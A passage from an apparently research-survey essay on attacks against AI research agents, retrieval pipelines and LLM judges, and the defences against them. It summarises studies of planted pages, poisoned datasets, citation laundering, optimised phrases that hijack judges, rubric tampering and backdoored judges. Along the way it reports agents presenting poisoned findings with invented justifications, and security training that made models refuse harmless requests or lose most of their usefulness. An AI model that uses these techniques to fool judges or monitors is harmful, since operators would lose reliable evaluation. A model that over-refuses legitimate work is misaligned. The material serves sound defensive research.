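A planted page need not be false. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four benchmarks and rewrote each one slightly so that its answer changed. They then asked agents the original questions but gave them true documents that answered the rewritten ones. For example, an agent asked which film officially won Best Picture might find an accurate page about the film that the presenters announced by mistake. The water-filter pipeline could similarly turn an accurate statement that Tarnwell removes 99% of chlorine into a claim about lead.

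Across 12 model-benchmark pairs, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi Deep Research on xbench, where it gave the neighbouring question's answer in 27% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points on the same benchmark. In a sample of 100 runs per model, the planted snippets appeared every time, but Tongyi opened a planted document in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. True evidence can also help. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case Gemini used the neighbouring answer as a clue.

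Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer more often when the document appeared late in the search (15% of runs) than when it appeared early (9%). A prompt telling GPT-5 mini to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports cut adoption from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the planted documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. A defence would need to check whether the evidence answers the user's question, since every document was true and fact-checking each one would not have helped.

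### Poisoned data, distorted conclusions

The same weakness affects agents that analyse data before writing. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered public datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of autonomous vehicles. Each altered dataset favoured a chosen conclusion that either rejected or exaggerated a finding supported by the genuine data. The researchers kept the files in private repositories that looked public to the agents, and no user prompt mentioned a dataset.

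Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI carried out 450 research runs. They retrieved the altered data in 84.2% of runs and presented the distorted finding without a caveat in 49.6%, or about 59% of the runs that retrieved it. They flagged the manipulation in 6%. Alterations that rejected a finding worked about as well as those that exaggerated one.

Some agents that found both datasets criticised the methods behind the genuine one and accepted the altered one. Others credited the altered data with safeguards its description never mentioned, such as pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. More evidence therefore does not automatically correct an error, because a generator can accept the false data over the genuine data and then produce reasons for that choice.

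Gyevnár and colleagues next compared two defences. When they told the agent to behave as a careful scientist, 16.7% of runs ended in an unqualified false conclusion. With an audit, none of 150 runs did. The audit checked for papers that used the dataset, signs of use by other people, statistical anomalies and disagreement with related datasets, and it warned the agent about poisoning. Disagreement with related data and simple anomalies, such as impossible values, best predicted a high-risk rating. The researchers did not test the audit on datasets built to pass it, and a patient attacker could avoid impossible values or publish several datasets that agree.

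### Citation laundering

Citations are supposed to help readers catch errors the generator missed, but a false claim can gain credibility when a report correctly cites a real page for it. Luo and colleagues call this *citation laundering*.

The Tarnwell claim passes a citation check for this reason. The guide links to the forum thread, which contains the brand, the figure and the description of the test, and the checker never looks for the laboratory. A false claim that the generator copies exactly can score better than a true one that it paraphrases loosely.

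A stricter rule could require a link to the laboratory's own report. The forum comment alone would then not be enough, but someone who invented a test could also publish a fake page for the laboratory. *From Fluent to Verifiable*, a 2026 proposal for auditing research agents, recommends linking claims to evidence in a way that shows contradictions. This would help if another page reported a different result for Tarnwell, but not if nobody had published an honest test of the filter.

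Rereading the sources helps when the error arose inside the pipeline. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), models that saw only a misled agent's report repeated its error 95–98% of the time, and access to the accurate original source cut that rate to zero. The Tarnwell case differs because the error is in the original source.

Guo uses "citation laundering" for a different attack, in which a planted page causes a false answer and the model credits it to a trusted page that does not contain it. To detect the mismatch, Guo removes each source in turn and measures how far the model's answer shifts. If Δᵢ is the shift from removing source i, and c is the cited source, then

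citation gap = (largest Δᵢ among all sources) − Δ_c.

A positive gap means that another page influenced the answer more than the cited page did. For the Tarnwell claim the gap would be zero, because the answer cites the forum thread that produced the claim. Guo's test detects when an answer cites the wrong page, but not when the cited page is itself false.

*GEOHunter* (2026) traced a commercial network of 3,755 accounts that publish promotional articles on three Chinese content platforms. All nine AI assistants in the study cited the network's articles, and the assistants' answers repeated its claims. The articles made up 4.5–20% of cited pages, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed articles to the network.

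### Answering from each source separately

To keep one bad page from misleading a generator that reads ten together, a designer can have the generator read each page separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this design called RobustRAG. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a search has found.

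In the simplest set-up, the model answers the question from each page separately, or replies that it doesn't know. A program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any page. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) notes that the model still reads each raw page to produce the separate answers, so a planted instruction can control the answer from its own page, but it cannot affect the answers from other pages.

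The guarantee is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question decided by majority vote. Suppose the search returns k pages and an attacker can insert up to k′ of them, pushing out the k′ lowest-ranked honest pages. Among the k − k′ honest pages that remain, let a be the number of votes for the leading answer and b the number for the runner-up. If

a − b > k′,

nothing the attacker writes can change the winner. With ten pages, two of them planted, eight honest pages remain. If five choose filter A, two choose filter B and one abstains, two planted votes can raise B only to four. For free text, Xiang and colleagues work through every set of keywords that the attacker could cause to survive and take the worst resulting answer.

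With one planted page in ten, the defence guaranteed a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions, even against an attacker who knew how it worked. These figures are minimums. On a set of news questions, one model with the defence had a guaranteed accuracy of 38% but scored 72% against the attacks tested. Without the defence, the same model scored 5–16%. Calculating the guarantee requires clean pages and the correct answer, so it describes performance on a test set, and an editor cannot use it to check whether a particular guide is safe.

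The method also assumes that honest pages with useful information outnumber planted ones. When five of the ten pages were planted, the guarantee fell to zero. In the research-agent experiments by Pan and colleagues, more than half of the retrieved documents contained planted content.

A single planted page can be enough if nobody else has written about the subject. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword survives if it appears in at least

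min(0.2n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of pages that gave an answer at all. If ten pages name a best filter for lead, the threshold is two, and a lone forum thread naming Tarnwell fails. If the question is how much lead Tarnwell removes, nine pages may have no answer. Then n is 1, the threshold is 0.2, and the 99% figure survives on the strength of one comment.

Reducing answers to keywords also loses detail, which matters for a pipeline that writes whole articles. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) still gets a separate answer from each document, but uses the answers only to choose documents. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the program keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie. The generator then receives the full text of those documents. When the top-ranked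 document contained a planted instruction, biographies written by Llama 3.2 3B scored 71 out of 100 with this method and 53 with RobustRAG.

Shen and colleagues prove that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker rarely errs, the chance of selecting only honest documents approaches certainty as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that planted answers contradict honest ones. A comment that only adds Tarnwell to a list of good filters may contradict nothing and stay in the set. Preferring high-ranked pages also gives little protection when the comment sits on a popular thread.

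Neither guarantee carries over to many rounds of search. Both assume that the question is fixed and that the attacker controls only a limited number of the retrieved pages. But a planted page that loses the vote on the best filter can still prompt a search for the Tarnwell test. If the attacker controls most of the results of that search, the limit no longer holds.

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that do not require combining information from several pages, and suggest splitting harder ones into simple sub-questions. The guarantee would then weaken with each sub-question. If three sub-questions each had an independent 38% chance of being covered by the guarantee, all three would be covered about 5.5% of the time (0.38³). Even this calculation assumes that no sub-question came from a planted page.

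## Experiments on judges

### What a judge receives

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function

R = P(X, C),

where X is the text to evaluate, C is the context and R is the verdict. The context contains the rubric, meaning the written criteria and scoring rules, and may also include worked examples or source pages. When X is a single text, the judge usually gives it a score. When X is a pair, the judge picks the better one, and when X is a longer list, it ranks the entries or names a winner.

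The operator normally writes the rubric, but X comes from elsewhere. In the water-filter pipeline, X is the buyer's guide, which can't be fully trusted even though the operator's own generator wrote it, because it may quote the forum thread or repeat its claims. If the judge opens the cited pages, the thread also enters C. In other settings, whoever wrote X has a direct interest in the verdict, as when a model marks a student's essay, ranks competing models' answers or reviews a manuscript in which the author has hidden a prompt.

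Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 works and selected 45 for detailed review. Only nine of the 45 are about attacks. Eight of these cover attacks on a judge, and the ninth uses a judge to refine an attack on another system. The field is young, with three of the 45 works dating from 2024 and 33 from 2025. The survey included preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, so it may have missed good work by newcomers.

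### The first attacks

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) showed in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* that a phrase of a few words could raise the score of any text containing it. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the three researchers found these phrases using one small model, and the phrases also worked on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Judges that compared two texts were less affected by the phrases than judges that scored a single text.

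Later in 2024, Shi, Yuan and colleagues showed that having a judge compare answers was not enough protection on its own. Their attacker wrote one of the candidate answers and could not see the others. They used automated optimisation to write the planted text, and the judge chose the attacker's answer in 89–99% of cases, depending on the model and test set. The best handwritten attack reached about 40%. Text optimised against Llama 3 8B also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4, so an attacker did not need access to the judge's model. The three detectors they tried missed 40–100% of the attacks.

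### Control of the text and control of the prompt

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested four attacks on five judge models across four tasks: predicting which answer people prefer, assessing answers to search queries, comparing chatbots and reviewing code. Each combination of model, task and attack used 50 samples. An attack succeeded if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. The table compares a plain planted instruction with an automated search for more effective wording.

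| Judge model | Plain instruction | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

The smaller differences could be due to chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reports these results again, gives margins of error of six to seven points. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus therefore cannot be ranked against each other, though both clearly did better than the Gemma models. Averaged over the five models, the automated search succeeded 67–69% of the time on the preference and search tasks but 52% on code review.

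Maloyan and Namiot also distinguished attackers who control only the judged text, like a student submitting an essay, from attackers who can alter the judge's prompt, including its rubric. Depending on the attack, the first kind succeeded 36–53% of the time and the second 47–69%. The difference ranged from 11.5 to 16.4 percentage points and averaged about 14, though the survey gives the average as 15. The averages across the five models fall between the rates for the two kinds of attacker, so the table above probably pools them and overstates what someone who controls only the judged text could achieve.

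Even the lower figures apply only when the attacker's text reaches the judge intact. An attacker who plants text in a forum comment must first get it past the research agent and the generator. If the text survived into the draft in a hypothetical 10% of runs and then changed the verdict 45% of the time, the average for the weaker attacker, the attack would succeed in 4.5% of runs. A judge that opens the cited pages reads the comment directly, so the text no longer has to survive into the draft.

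An outsider would not usually have access to the judge's prompt, but some designs could provide indirect access, such as one in which a model writes a new rubric for each guide from the research notes. An invented buying criterion like those Luo and colleagues planted could then become a scoring rule.

Small changes to a rubric can make a judge less accurate in ways that are hard to detect. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), as summarised by Al Masoud and colleagues, Ding and colleagues edited rubrics so that a judge still performed well on its usual validation tests but lost accuracy on targeted topics, by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics as better written than the originals, so a human reviewer might well have approved them.

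An attacker can also compromise a judge before deployment. *BadJudge* (Tong et al., 2025) found that corrupting 1% of a judge's training data was enough to triple the attacker's score. The weakest attacker in the study could only plant text on the web for a developer to collect, and still raised scores by 20%. Checking the finished pipeline's inputs would not remove a weakness the judge had already learned.

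### Format, task and template

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models, including GPT-5 in a later revision. The researchers generated deliberately poor answers, checked by hand that they were poor, and added the attacks. In the scoring format, the judge received only the poor answer. In the pairwise format, it also received a good reference answer, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

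On machine translation, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time in the scoring format and 51.1% in the pairwise format. The two figures measure different things. A scoring attack counted as successful if the score rose by more than a separate measure of text quality did, by any margin. Across seven attacks, the success rate for GPT-5 was 82.8%, but the average margin was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. An attack that adds one point matters only if the guide was just below the approval threshold.

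The pairwise rate counts every failure to choose the reference answer, including ordinary mistakes. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 50% even without an attack. This concern is realistic because Al Masoud and colleagues list a preference for certain positions among the known biases of judges.

Li and colleagues also tested longer lists with one model. The attacked answer won less often as the number of candidates grew from two to ten, with the sharpest drop between two and three. Chance alone would produce some of that drop, since a judge choosing at random would pick the attacked answer half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three.

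Judges were easier to manipulate on tasks with looser criteria. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the pairwise attack success rate was 69.6% for text summaries and 28–31% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. A buyer's guide is more like a summary than a mathematics problem, so the rate for a pipeline judge is probably nearer the upper end of this range.

The prompt template, the fixed wording around the judged text, made a large difference. With one attack held constant, the pairwise rate for Mistral 7B was 37.5% under a basic template and 96.3% under the more elaborate Arena-Hard template. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 6.7% to zero between the same two templates but reached 73.3% under a third, from Google. An operator therefore cannot assume that a template that protects one model will protect another.

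Li and colleagues then searched for a better template by changing one component at a time, and reduced Mistral's rate under the same attack to 14.2%. The new template tells the judge to write its own answer before reading the candidates. That instruction alone cannot explain the improvement, because Arena-Hard includes it too.

Li and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba. Standard attacks barely changed its scores. A more elaborate attack raised them sharply, but they tried it on only one example, and the scores rose and fell erratically as they varied the input. The test shows that the service can fail, but one example is too few to estimate how often.

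### What the defences cost

Most defences for judges either screen the judged text or change how the judge reads it. A *perplexity check* measures how improbable a text is under a language model. This can help detect automatically optimised attacks, which often contain odd strings of words. An instruction filter searches for typical command phrases. A moderation model is a separate classifier trained on examples of attacks. *Re-tokenisation* breaks the text into different word pieces before the judge reads it, which can disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording.

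Li and colleagues compared their eight defences on machine translation, where about 60% of attacks succeeded when no defence was used. For defences that block suspicious text, utility in the table is the share of honest inputs accepted. For the others, it is how closely the judge's scores on honest text match its usual scores.

| Defence | Attack success remaining | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% |
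| Perplexity check on sections of the text | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language model asked to detect attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Perplexity check on the whole text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Structured prompt with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Delimiters around the judged text | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Added warning in the prompt | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Task instructions repeated after the text | 63.8% | 92.2% |

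The defences that stopped many attacks also disrupted much honest work. Li and colleagues consider the language-model detector the best compromise, but it rejected a third of honest inputs. In a pipeline that publishes hundreds of guides, someone would have to review those rejections by hand. The last four defences left most judgements intact but stopped few or no attacks. Results also varied widely between language pairs. None of the attackers knew which defence they faced, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

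The thesis by Maloyan compares filters with committees, in which several models judge the same text and the majority verdict stands. It lists these success rates for the automated search:

| Defence | Rate in the thesis |
|---|---|
| Moderation model | 67.5% |
| Instruction filter | 63.7% |
| Perplexity check | 58.4% |
| All three filters together | 42.1% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five models | 26.8% |
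| Committee of seven models | 19.3% |

The table mixes two quantities, so the committees' far better figures are not directly comparable with the filters'. The 2025 paper by Maloyan and Namiot reports the filter figures as evasion rates, meaning the share of attacks the filter missed. A missed attack can still fail to change the verdict. Suppose an attack would succeed 60% of the time against an unprotected judge. If a perplexity check misses 58.4% of attacks, and detection is unrelated to success, the attack gets past both the check and the judge in about 35% of cases (0.6 × 0.584). The check would then do slightly better than the committee of three. Neither quantity includes honest texts that a filter wrongly rejects.

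The choice of baseline also makes the committees look more effective. Maloyan reports that committees of five to seven models reduced the attack's success by 47–55 points compared with Gemma 3 4B, the most vulnerable single judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, the improvement is 16 points with five models and 24 with seven. A committee of three improves on Claude by less than four points, which is within the margin of error. An operator who already uses a strong judge can therefore expect a much smaller improvement than the one reported, and a committee of seven needs about seven times the computation.

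### When committee members fail together

How much a committee helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose an attack fools each of three judges 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

or 21.6%. If the judges always fail together, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, exactly as often as one judge would be. With seven independent judges the figure falls to 12.6%, but seven judges that always fail together are still wrong 30% of the time.

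Real committees fall somewhere in between. *Effective votes* are the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the actual panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations with a correlation of 0.36 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. As a panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.36 even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.8.

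Using different kinds of judges helps more than adding judges. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The full panel still did better than any single judge.

A simple model applies these measurements to the example by assuming that the three judges behave as a single judge in 39% of cases and err independently in the rest, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.39. The majority is then wrong 24.9% of the time, so the committee provides about 60% of the error reduction that three independent judges would.

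These correlations come from ordinary mistakes, and an attack could produce higher ones because every judge reads the same planted text. The evidence on whether attacks transfer between judges is mixed. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, attacks developed on one open model worked on another 50–63% of the time, but on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus at most 35% of the time. The earlier attack by Shi and colleagues transferred to such models far more often. An attacker who knows which judges are on the committee could also optimise the text against all of them at once.

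The usual mathematical argument for committees is the Condorcet jury theorem. It states that a majority becomes more reliable as members are added, provided that they err independently and each is right more than half the time. Maloyan points out that under the strongest attack, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were right more than half the time. Adding independent judges that are wrong more than half the time makes the majority less reliable. For example, if an attack fools each of three such judges 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time. Maloyan hypothesizes that mixed committees nevertheless worked because an attack tailored to one model often failed on the others.

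### A hijacked judge and a misinformed one

Suppose the judge approves a buyer's guide that ranks Tarnwell first. It may have followed a planted instruction, regardless of the rubric. Or it may have applied the rubric and approved the guide because it is clear, covers the requested criteria, and matches its cited sources. The 99% figure is false, but a careful human with the same rubric and pages might have approved the guide too. An operator who has found the instruction can tell which happened by deleting it and running the judge again. The verdict will probably change if the judge was following the instruction, and it will not change if the judge was applying the rubric to false information.

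Some judges fall between these cases because they misapply the rubric without receiving any instruction. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Ye and colleagues (2024) that tested judges for 12 biases, including deference to authority and a preference for longer answers. Al Masoud and colleagues also warn that fluent, well-formatted text can earn high marks despite factual errors. A judge that defers to authority might give the Tarnwell claim extra credit for mentioning an independent laboratory, even if the only criterion in the rubric is whether the source supports the claim. Judges also tend to prefer text that their own model wrote, which is a reason not to use one model as both generator and judge.

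The experiments on defences above mostly concern hijacking. The terminology in Maloyan's thesis can obscure this, because it divides attacks into "instruction" and "content" attacks and recommends committees against content attacks. But both attacks it classes as content attacks end in a planted command, so the committee results do not show that voting protects against false claims that come without instructions.

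The next table shows which problem each defence can address. For the first four rows, the last column follows from how the defence works.

| Defence | Judge hijacked by planted text | Rubric applied correctly to a cited falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity checks, instruction filters, moderation models and attack detectors | Catch some attacks but also block honest text | No help: a fluent false claim contains nothing for them to find |
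| Re-tokenisation | Stops many attacks but distorts ordinary verdicts | No help: the claim keeps its meaning |
| Comparing two drafts | Some protection, less against optimised attacks | No help if both drafts repeat the claim from the same notes |
| Committee of different models | Helps when members fail separately | Little help if every member sees the same false evidence |
| Checking claims and sources against outside evidence | Not designed for this | Can help if independent evidence exists |

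Defences in the last row have to give the judge information it lacks. Li and colleagues recommend supplementing a judge's verdict with factual checks, tests that run any code, and formal checks of any mathematics. In the experiments on generators, Schlichtkrull's background checks and the dataset audit by Gyevnár and colleagues both helped by supplying information missing from the text under review. For Tarnwell, the judge would need evidence about whether the laboratory exists and whether anyone else has tested the filter. To guard against citation laundering, it would also need a rubric that treats an untraceable test as a reason to reject the claim.

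## Experiments on marking outside text as data

A developer can mark a web page as data before a model reads it, and teach the model not to follow instructions in marked text. This takes little effort and doesn't change the pipeline's design, because the research agent, generator and judge exchange the same material as before. Training can make the marking more effective. But no separate program enforces the mark, so it has no effect if the model ignores it. In the judge experiments by Li and colleagues, delimiters and warnings in the prompt stopped few or no attacks.

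### Marking the page itself

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) introduced three techniques, together called *spotlighting*. Each marks the outside text and explains the mark in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions.

*Delimiting* puts a symbol before and after the page, with an instruction that the model obey nothing in between. *Datamarking* replaces every space in the page with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text. *Encoding* converts the page to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model decodes it while working.

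Hines and colleagues tested these techniques on 1,000 generated documents, each with a planted command to reply with one keyword and nothing else. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, 50–60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo also did much worse on ordinary tasks with encoded text, so it may have missed some commands because it misread the documents. GPT-4 handled encoded text well, and the researchers recommend encoding only for highly capable models.

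The experiments counted an attack as successful only if the reply abandoned the summary altogether. By a similar rule, a research agent that wrote a complete buyer's guide but ranked Tarnwell first would count as having resisted the attack.

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can use them to make the page appear to end early. They suggest a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/Nᵏ, which is about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30.

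A random marker is hard to forge, but the model may still ignore it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in emails. This version worked mainly by breaking the attack's trigger words into unfamiliar tokens. The benefit may therefore come more from garbling the attack, as with re-tokenisation for judges, than from the model understanding what the marker means.

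### Ranking who may give instructions

The *instruction hierarchy* relies on training the model instead of changing the text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the system message first, the user's messages second, the model's own output third and the output of tools last. A web page reaches a research agent as tool output, so it has the least authority. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

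Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In the first, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts at different priority levels and trained the model to follow all the parts. In the second, they planted an instruction at a lower level and trained the model to answer as if the instruction were absent. For web pages, they trained another model to write planted instructions that confused the first model.

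Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on attack types left out of training, but the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks.

The training was stricter than the policy it was meant to teach. Under the policy, a model asked for a match score may follow a page's link to it. But the training examples taught models to ignore every instruction they found while browsing. A model that fully learned to do this might also ignore a certification body's instruction to look up each water filter in a separate register.

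Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, updated the method for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. By then OpenAI had added a level for application developers between the system and the user, and the researchers wrote this newer policy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions at level i allow, starting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

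Suppose the editor asks for a guide that ranks filters only by lead removal. The procedure discards a comment on a web page that calls for a ranking by price, because it conflicts with the request. Read literally, though, the rule keeps a comment that asks for a mention of Tarnwell, since nothing in the request conflicts with it.

During training, an attacking model wrote messages that conflicted with a higher-ranked rule, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule and rewarded it accordingly. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Performance in ordinary use fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 71% to 66%.

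*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels. More levels would let a pipeline distinguish more kinds of instruction, but the levels rank authority to give orders, not credibility. A certified laboratory and an anonymous forum user may both have no authority over the agent, yet the editor would want the agent to believe the laboratory.

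Training a model to respect labels also makes a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that such models give more influence to whatever a privileged tag encloses. If a program mistakenly puts a forum comment under the user's tag, the training makes the model more likely to follow any instructions an attacker has written in it.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

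Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) designed *StruQ* to give language models a defence like the parameterised queries that protect databases. A program in front of the model accepts the instruction and the data separately, then joins them with separators made of reserved tokens that have no other use. It deletes any copies of the separators from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. The researchers trained the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, which the correct answer ignored.

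The model still processes both channels as one sequence, and training has only made it less likely to follow instructions in the second. On Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. An automated search that used Llama's internal calculations to optimise the attack still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. General answer quality barely changed.

StruQ's training shows the model the right answer but not the wrong one. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added the wrong one. For each input x that contains a planted instruction, let y₁ be an answer to the real instruction and y₂ an answer to the planted one. Training reduces

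loss = −log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r(y) = β × log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)).

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start r is zero for both answers, so the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the model's preference for the right answer over the hijacked one increases. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest attack succeeded 45% of the time after StruQ training and 8% after SecAlign training, with no drop in general answer quality.

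*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, which applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and ran it on AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents with tools. No attacks succeeded, but utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, a loss that the first evaluation had missed. SecAlign's training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's request, so the model returned nothing.

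The researchers then put about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data and trained the model on its own earlier answers instead of an older model's. With these changes, Llama 3.3 70B's utility on AgentDojo rose to 84.5%, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the untrained model. Only Llama 3.3 70B gained utility over its untrained version, and the cause is unclear. Qwen3.6-27B's results were more typical. Its utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, and its attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

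The improved model also became better at rewriting imperative sentences without carrying them out, succeeding 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. A research agent needs this skill to summarise a forum thread full of advice. The researchers did not test attacks that spread mutually reinforcing instructions across several sources, which an agent that reads hundreds of pages could well encounter.

### Building the source into the model

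Separators mark where a block of data begins and ends, but the model has to track which block each word came from. *ASIDE* (2025) instead marks each token of data. A model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates that vector by 90 degrees if the token is data. A model with this change separated instructions from data better than an ordinary model did, without safety training, but the researchers studied only single exchanges.

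Zhang, Huang and Gu went further in *Origin Is All You Need* (September 2026) and changed how information flows between sources. The application gives every token a number from 0 to 3, called a ring: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted content. The model multiplies a learned representation of the ring by a learned factor, which keeps the signal from fading in later layers, and adds the result to the token's usual representation.

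The second change affects *attention*, the calculation that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. The score between tokens i and j becomes

(qᵢ · kⱼ) ÷ √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The first term is the usual score, which depends on what the tokens contain, and the second depends only on their rings. Before the security training, the researchers set B to a large negative number wherever a token from the model or the user would draw on untrusted content, and to zero elsewhere. If B were −5, for example, an untrusted token's weight would be multiplied by about 0.007 before the model rescales the weights to add up to one.

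Zhang, Huang and Gu modified four existing models. They retrained each one on 105,000 general examples to work with the new parts, then on 60,200 examples about ignoring injections. For comparison, they also gave unmodified models the security training. On a test set from the same source as that training, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time with either design. The two designs differed on three unfamiliar test sets. The table shows results for the largest of these, which has 8,256 text-classification cases. The last column is the share of general requests on which another model preferred the modified model's answer to the original's, so 50% means equal quality.

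| Model | Attack success, no defence | Security training only | New architecture and training | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 33.8% | 13.9% | 0.05% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 3.7% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% | 42.7% |

No attack succeeded on the other two unfamiliar sets. When the researchers switched off B in the finished models, success rates on the unfamiliar sets rose to between 12% and 98%, so most of the protection comes from the change to attention. Two automated attacks with full access to the modified Llama model succeeded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 50% against the original.

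These are the best security figures for any label in this section, but the design achieves them by making it hard for the model to use untrusted text at all. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that it suppresses legitimate retrieved content in ring 3 just as it suppresses an attack. In their security training data, only the planted instruction was in ring 3 and the legitimate text around it was in ring 2, but an application could label text that precisely only if it already knew where the attack was.

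In the water-filter pipeline, the simple policy is to put the whole forum thread in ring 3. That would suppress the planted instruction and the false 99% figure, but also every honest comment. If the operator puts the thread in ring 2, the planted instruction counts as permitted content. A finer policy could separate a page's main text from its comments if the browsing tool preserves the page's structure. The utility test would not reveal any of this, because it consists of general requests with no retrieved pages.

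### Rewriting the page before the agent reads it

Another approach removes suspicious wording instead of marking it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, June 2026) tested this alongside several ways of prompting the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote each document in neutral language before the agent saw it. The tests covered 45 invented financial, legal and general documents, each with a planted passage. Some passages were blunt commands, while others imitated the document's style, such as a fake analyst's comment that a fund was low-risk.

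The study consisted of 3,510 trials. Each combination of model, defence and type of attack had 90 trials, or 45 if the defence was Llama Guard 4, a classifier that blocks documents it labels unsafe. The table shows the attack success rate for camouflaged passages, followed by utility across both types of attack.

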